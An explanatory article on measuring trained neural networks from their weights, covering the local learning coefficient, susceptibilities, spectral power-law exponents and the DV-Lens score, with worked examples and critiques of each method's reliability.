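Researchers can compute one number from all of a network's weights, which avoids dividing the network into parts. Most such numbers are meant to measure how complex a trained network is. Counting parameters can overstate complexity. For example, the model abx has two parameters, a and b, but the data determine only their product. The best-developed measure is the learning coefficient, which Sumio Watanabe defined in 2001. It belongs to his singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models like abx, whose Fisher information matrix has no inverse.

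### How fast the good settings run out

Watanabe's coefficient described a whole class of models. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to a single trained network. Start from trained weights where the loss is at a minimum, and collect all nearby settings whose loss is above that minimum by less than a tolerance ε. Call the volume of this collection V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and

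V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (Some models need an extra logarithmic factor, which leaves λ unchanged.)

In an ordinary model with two parameters, the loss near its minimum looks like w₁² + w₂². The settings within the tolerance ε fill a circle of radius √ε, with area πε, so λ = 1. With d parameters, they fill a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to (√ε)^d = ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If the loss is steeper in some directions than in others, the ball becomes an ellipsoid, which changes the constant c but not the exponent.

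Now take abx, with a true product of 6. Apart from a constant factor, the loss above the minimum is (ab − 6)², so a setting is good enough if ab lies between 6 − √ε and 6 + √ε. These settings form a narrow band along the curve ab = 6. For a given a, the value of b can vary over a range of width 2√ε/a. Adding up these widths from a = 1.9 to a = 2.1 gives an area of

2√ε × ln(2.1/1.9) ≈ 0.2 ε^(1/2)

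so λ = 1/2, the same as for a model with one parameter. A tolerance 100 times smaller makes the area ten times smaller. With two independent parameters it would be 100 times smaller.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the general rule that λ = r/2 if small changes to the weights can move the outputs in r independent ways and r is the same throughout the neighbourhood. In abx, changing a or b changes only the slope, so r is 1. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance contributes 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2, so λ is not always half a count of directions. Doubling λ gives an effective number of parameters, which need not be a whole number.

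Rescaling a hidden unit doesn't change λ, and neither does any other smooth, reversible change of variables. Such a change stretches or squeezes small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects c but not the exponent λ. Older measures of how flat a minimum is can change under rescaling. For example, the curvature of the abx loss is proportional to a² + b², which is 13 at (2, 3) and 37 at (1, 6), although both settings compute 6x.

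### Why the exponent counts as complexity

Lau and colleagues describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small error has to be halved. Watanabe's theory also gives it a role in choosing between solutions. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, prefers regions where

n × loss + λ ln n

is small, where n is the number of cases. Suppose solution A has a loss 0.00001 lower than solution B, but a λ higher by 1. With a million cases, A gains 10 from its better fit and loses 13.8 for its complexity, so the learner prefers B. With ten million cases A gains 100 and loses 16.1, so the preference reverses. When two solutions fit equally well, as *Patterning* (2026) notes, λ decides between them.

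This result is proved only for Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues suspect that something similar applies to gradient descent.

They also warn against taking a low λ to mean that a network has learned something simple. In their example, a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1 computes

w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

where f₁ simply returns its input and f₂ is a table of random values. Near w = 1, which gives f₁, the loss rises as the square of the distance, so λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, which gives the random table, the loss rises as w¹⁶, so λ is only 1/16. By this measure the table is the less complex solution, because this particular model can produce it with very little precision. The coefficient also says nothing about which function a network computes. It is 1/2 for abx whether the product is 6 or −6.

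### Sampling near the trained weights

Nobody can measure a volume in a space with a billion dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander near their trained values and record how much the loss rises on average. At each step the computer moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards their trained values and adds random noise. The estimate is

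λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss while wandering − loss at the trained weights)

The noise is set so that each steep direction, however steep, raises the average loss by (ln n)/(2n). The estimate is the total rise in average loss multiplied by n / ln n, so each steep direction adds 1/2 to it and a flat direction adds nothing. With a million cases, n / ln n is about 72,400, so a rise from 2.00 to 2.01 gives an estimate of 724, or about 1,450 effective parameters. An error of 0.0001 in the average loss would shift the estimate by about 7.

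Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together with no nonlinear function between them and whose exact coefficient is known. The estimates followed the true values closely across more than 500 random networks with up to 100 million parameters. For other networks there is usually no true value to compare with, so they recommend comparing estimates between similar models. They did this for ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with a lower coefficient and better accuracy on test photographs, even though most of the runs had reached a training loss of zero and so could not be distinguished by that loss.

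The estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the estimate is too high or the calculation breaks down. The estimate can also be negative if the weights move to a point with lower loss than where they started. Lau and colleagues had to choose the settings separately for each size of network, and they removed a few failed runs by hand. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also needed tuning to get stable estimates. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges, and that it is hard to tell whether it has without a known answer to compare against.

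Successive samples resemble one another, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones. Researchers can get a reliable measure of the sampling error by running several separate chains and comparing the results. This comparison won't reveal a bias that all the chains share because they use the same settings.

### Learning to match brackets

Lau and colleagues report that Hoogland and others have used the coefficient to detect sudden changes in small transformers as they learned to use earlier text as a guide. Ji and colleagues looked for similar changes in Pythia-1B, which has 154 saved versions from different points in training. The model's task was to close nested brackets of four types in the right order. It learns this gradually and incompletely, and by the end of training it predicts the correct closing bracket 59.5 per cent of the time.

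The standard sampler did not stay near the trained weights. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. Although the sampler moved far from the trained weights, its estimate tracked one stage of learning, in which the model came to represent the distance to the last unclosed bracket. A linear function of the activations explained 3 per cent of the variation in that distance at first and 68 per cent later in training. The estimate changed along with this percentage, with a rank correlation of 0.46 after adjustment for other trends. Measurements confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the weights did not detect this stage.

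Ji and colleagues also made measurements that stayed where the predictions hardly changed. They did this separately for each of the model's 144 components, which are its attention heads and feed-forward networks. In that region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so the estimate was little more than a count of steep directions. It was also an unstable count. Each direction contributes

½ × s/(1 + s)

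where s is its curvature multiplied by a number that the researcher chooses. A direction with s = 9 contributes 0.45, and one with s = 0.01 contributes 0.005. If the curvatures fell into a steep group and a flat group, a wide range of choices would give the same total. In Pythia-1B they are spread out without a gap, and raising the chosen number from 10,000 to a million raised the estimate about fifteenfold. A figure for the "effective parameters" of such a model means little unless the settings accompany it.

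The comparison with ablations had mixed results. Ji and colleagues had already identified a circuit of 26 components that take part in matching brackets, without using any of these measures. From one saved version of the model to the next, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in the harm done by removing it, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when they paired each component's curvature with the typical harm across the whole model, so the measure mostly followed the general course of training. The count of steep directions was more specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in harm for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it.

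In the finished model, estimates of the learning coefficient ranked the components similarly to ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. The coefficient can therefore show researchers when something changes during training, but they need ablations, probes or some other method to find out what changed.

### Susceptibilities

Another approach connects these measures to particular kinds of text. In physics, a material's magnetic susceptibility is how strongly it responds to a weak magnetic field. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat a small change in the data as the field and a part of the network, such as an attention head, as the material. They ask how the loss associated with that part would change if the data contained slightly more of one kind of text, such as computer code.

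Answering this doesn't require retraining, because the response equals a covariance that researchers can estimate by sampling.

1. Sample settings near the trained weights, changing only the weights of one head.
2. For each setting, record φ, the rise in the average loss on ordinary text.
3. Also record Δ, which is how much more the loss on a chosen token rises than the average loss.
4. Compute the susceptibility, −(mean of φΔ − mean of φ × mean of Δ).

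Suppose that two settings give φ = 0.1 and 0.3, and Δ = 0.1 and 0.5. The mean of φΔ is 0.08 and the product of the means is 0.06, so the susceptibility is −0.02. It is negative because the setting that does more damage overall does even more damage to this token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

Baker and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They estimated a susceptibility for every head on 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections, then used principal component analysis to look for patterns. The main pattern accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. It separated the beginnings of words from their ends, and all the heads shared it.

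The second pattern separated five heads from the other 11. Earlier ablations had identified the same five as the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" has appeared once and "Prior" appears again, this circuit makes "Art" more likely. The third pattern involved closing brackets. It included three heads that ablations had linked to bracket matching, but the correspondence was less clear.

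The induction circuit stood out in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained with different seeds. The parameter decompositions of the Goodfire model agreed less well, but Baker and colleagues' task is easier because the architecture already divides the network into 16 heads and the method only has to sort them. The second pattern accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in either layer, and without the earlier ablations a researcher might not have known to study it more closely than the third or fourth. Baker and colleagues also chose the token categories, such as word endings and closing brackets, that they used to describe the patterns.

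They consider the quality of the sampling their main limitation, and say that how the sampler's settings affect susceptibilities is poorly understood. Each component also needs its own set of samples, so studying large models takes a lot of computation.

### Measures that need no data

Some researchers have tried to judge a network from its weights alone. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed the best-known method in the late 2010s. For each weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. For the matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], these are 9 and 1. A large matrix gives thousands of eigenvalues, which cluster within a limited range in an untrained network. Training typically produces a long tail of larger ones. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to this tail, in which the density of eigenvalues near x is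 proportional to x^(−α). With α = 2, eigenvalues near 20 are a quarter as dense as those near 10, and with α = 4 they are a sixteenth as dense.

Among published models of the same family, the better ones tended to have smaller exponents. In a 2021 re-examination of networks from a public contest on predicting test accuracy, the exponents worked well among networks of the same depth but could fail when networks of different depths were pooled.

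Unlike the learning coefficient, the exponents can also change when weights are rescaled. Multiplying the first row of [[2, 1], [1, 2]] by 10 changes the eigenvalues of the matrix times its transpose from 9 and 1 to about 503 and 1.8. Rescaling a ReLU unit can change a row this much without changing the network's function. Training doesn't choose scales arbitrarily, so the exponents of real networks may still be informative, but they partly measure how the weights happen to be scaled.

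### DV-Lens and 48 language models

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, group weights by their effect on the words a model produces. For each column of a weight matrix, they estimate how the score of every token in the vocabulary would change if the activation that multiplies that column rose slightly. They average this effect over a set of prompts to account for the later layers. In 720 tests on nine models, the method correctly predicted the direction of change for 98 per cent of token scores, but it identified only 41 per cent of the tokens that would change most. Some columns have readable effects. One in Mistral-7B raises the scores for variants of "field" and lowers them for variants of "complete". Many others affect only a jumble of word fragments.

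Cui and colleagues compute a single score for a whole model. They sort the columns of each matrix into 32 groups, putting columns with similar effects on the vocabulary together. They then replace every column with its group's average and calculate what share of the matrix, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is lost. The score is the average loss over all the matrices. A high score means that weights with similar effects on the output still differ greatly from one another.

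The ranking of 48 language models by this score had a rank correlation of 0.904 with their ranking on five benchmarks (1 would mean identical rankings). The control was the same calculation with groups based on the raw weights, ignoring the vocabulary.

| Weights included | Correlation, grouped by effect on vocabulary | Correlation, grouped by raw weights | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
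| All | 0.904 | 0.800 | −0.02 to 0.31 |
| Queries | 0.794 | 0.653 | −0.07 to 0.46 |
| Keys | 0.701 | 0.519 | −0.08 to 0.53 |
| Values | 0.596 | 0.593 | −0.29 to 0.33 |
| Attention output | 0.743 | 0.689 | −0.02 to 0.21 |
| Feed-forward | 0.756 | 0.647 | −0.03 to 0.30 |

Every interval includes zero, so the study doesn't establish that the vocabulary makes the score more informative. The vocabulary version also needs 2,000 prompts, while the raw-weight version needs no data.

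Treating the 48 models as independent gives the correlation of 0.904 a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.95. But at least five of the models are versions of Mistral-7B and four are versions of the same Granite model, so they are not independent. Cui and colleagues partly address this by leaving out one family at a time, which changes the correlation very little.

Rescaling affects this score too. If two hidden units in the same group both have output weights (1, 0), replacing them with their average loses nothing. Rescaling one unit so that its output weights become (3, 0) doesn't change the function the network computes, but the average becomes (2, 0) and the replacement loses 20 per cent.

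### Whether model size would do as well

Larger models usually score higher on benchmarks, so a measure that reflected only size would also correlate with capability. Cui and colleagues do not report controlling for size. Their models range from 135 million to 14 billion parameters; 25 have at least 6 billion and the other 23 have 4 billion or fewer. A score that recorded only which of these two groups a model was in would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with capability if every model in the group of larger models were more capable than every model in the other. The real figure would be lower, because some small models outperform larger ones, but a measure of exact size could recover some of the difference.

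The DV-Lens score can also be expected to rise with size, because it uses 32 groups for every model, and 32 averages tend to capture less of a wide matrix than of a narrow one. Random groups of the same sizes gave a correlation of only 0.216, so width alone doesn't produce the result when the groups are meaningless, but it could still contribute when they are meaningful. A fairer test would compare the 21 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, or calculate the correlation with size held fixed. Until someone does this, the figure of 0.904 is not good evidence that the score reveals more about capability than the parameter count does.

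Cui and colleagues also trained six of the models on the answers to the benchmarks, one benchmark at a time. The models rose in the benchmark rankings, but their ranks on the DV-Lens score mostly moved by no more than one place. The researchers regard this as a strength, because a developer couldn't improve the score by training on the test. But nobody could have told from the score that the models had learned the answers.
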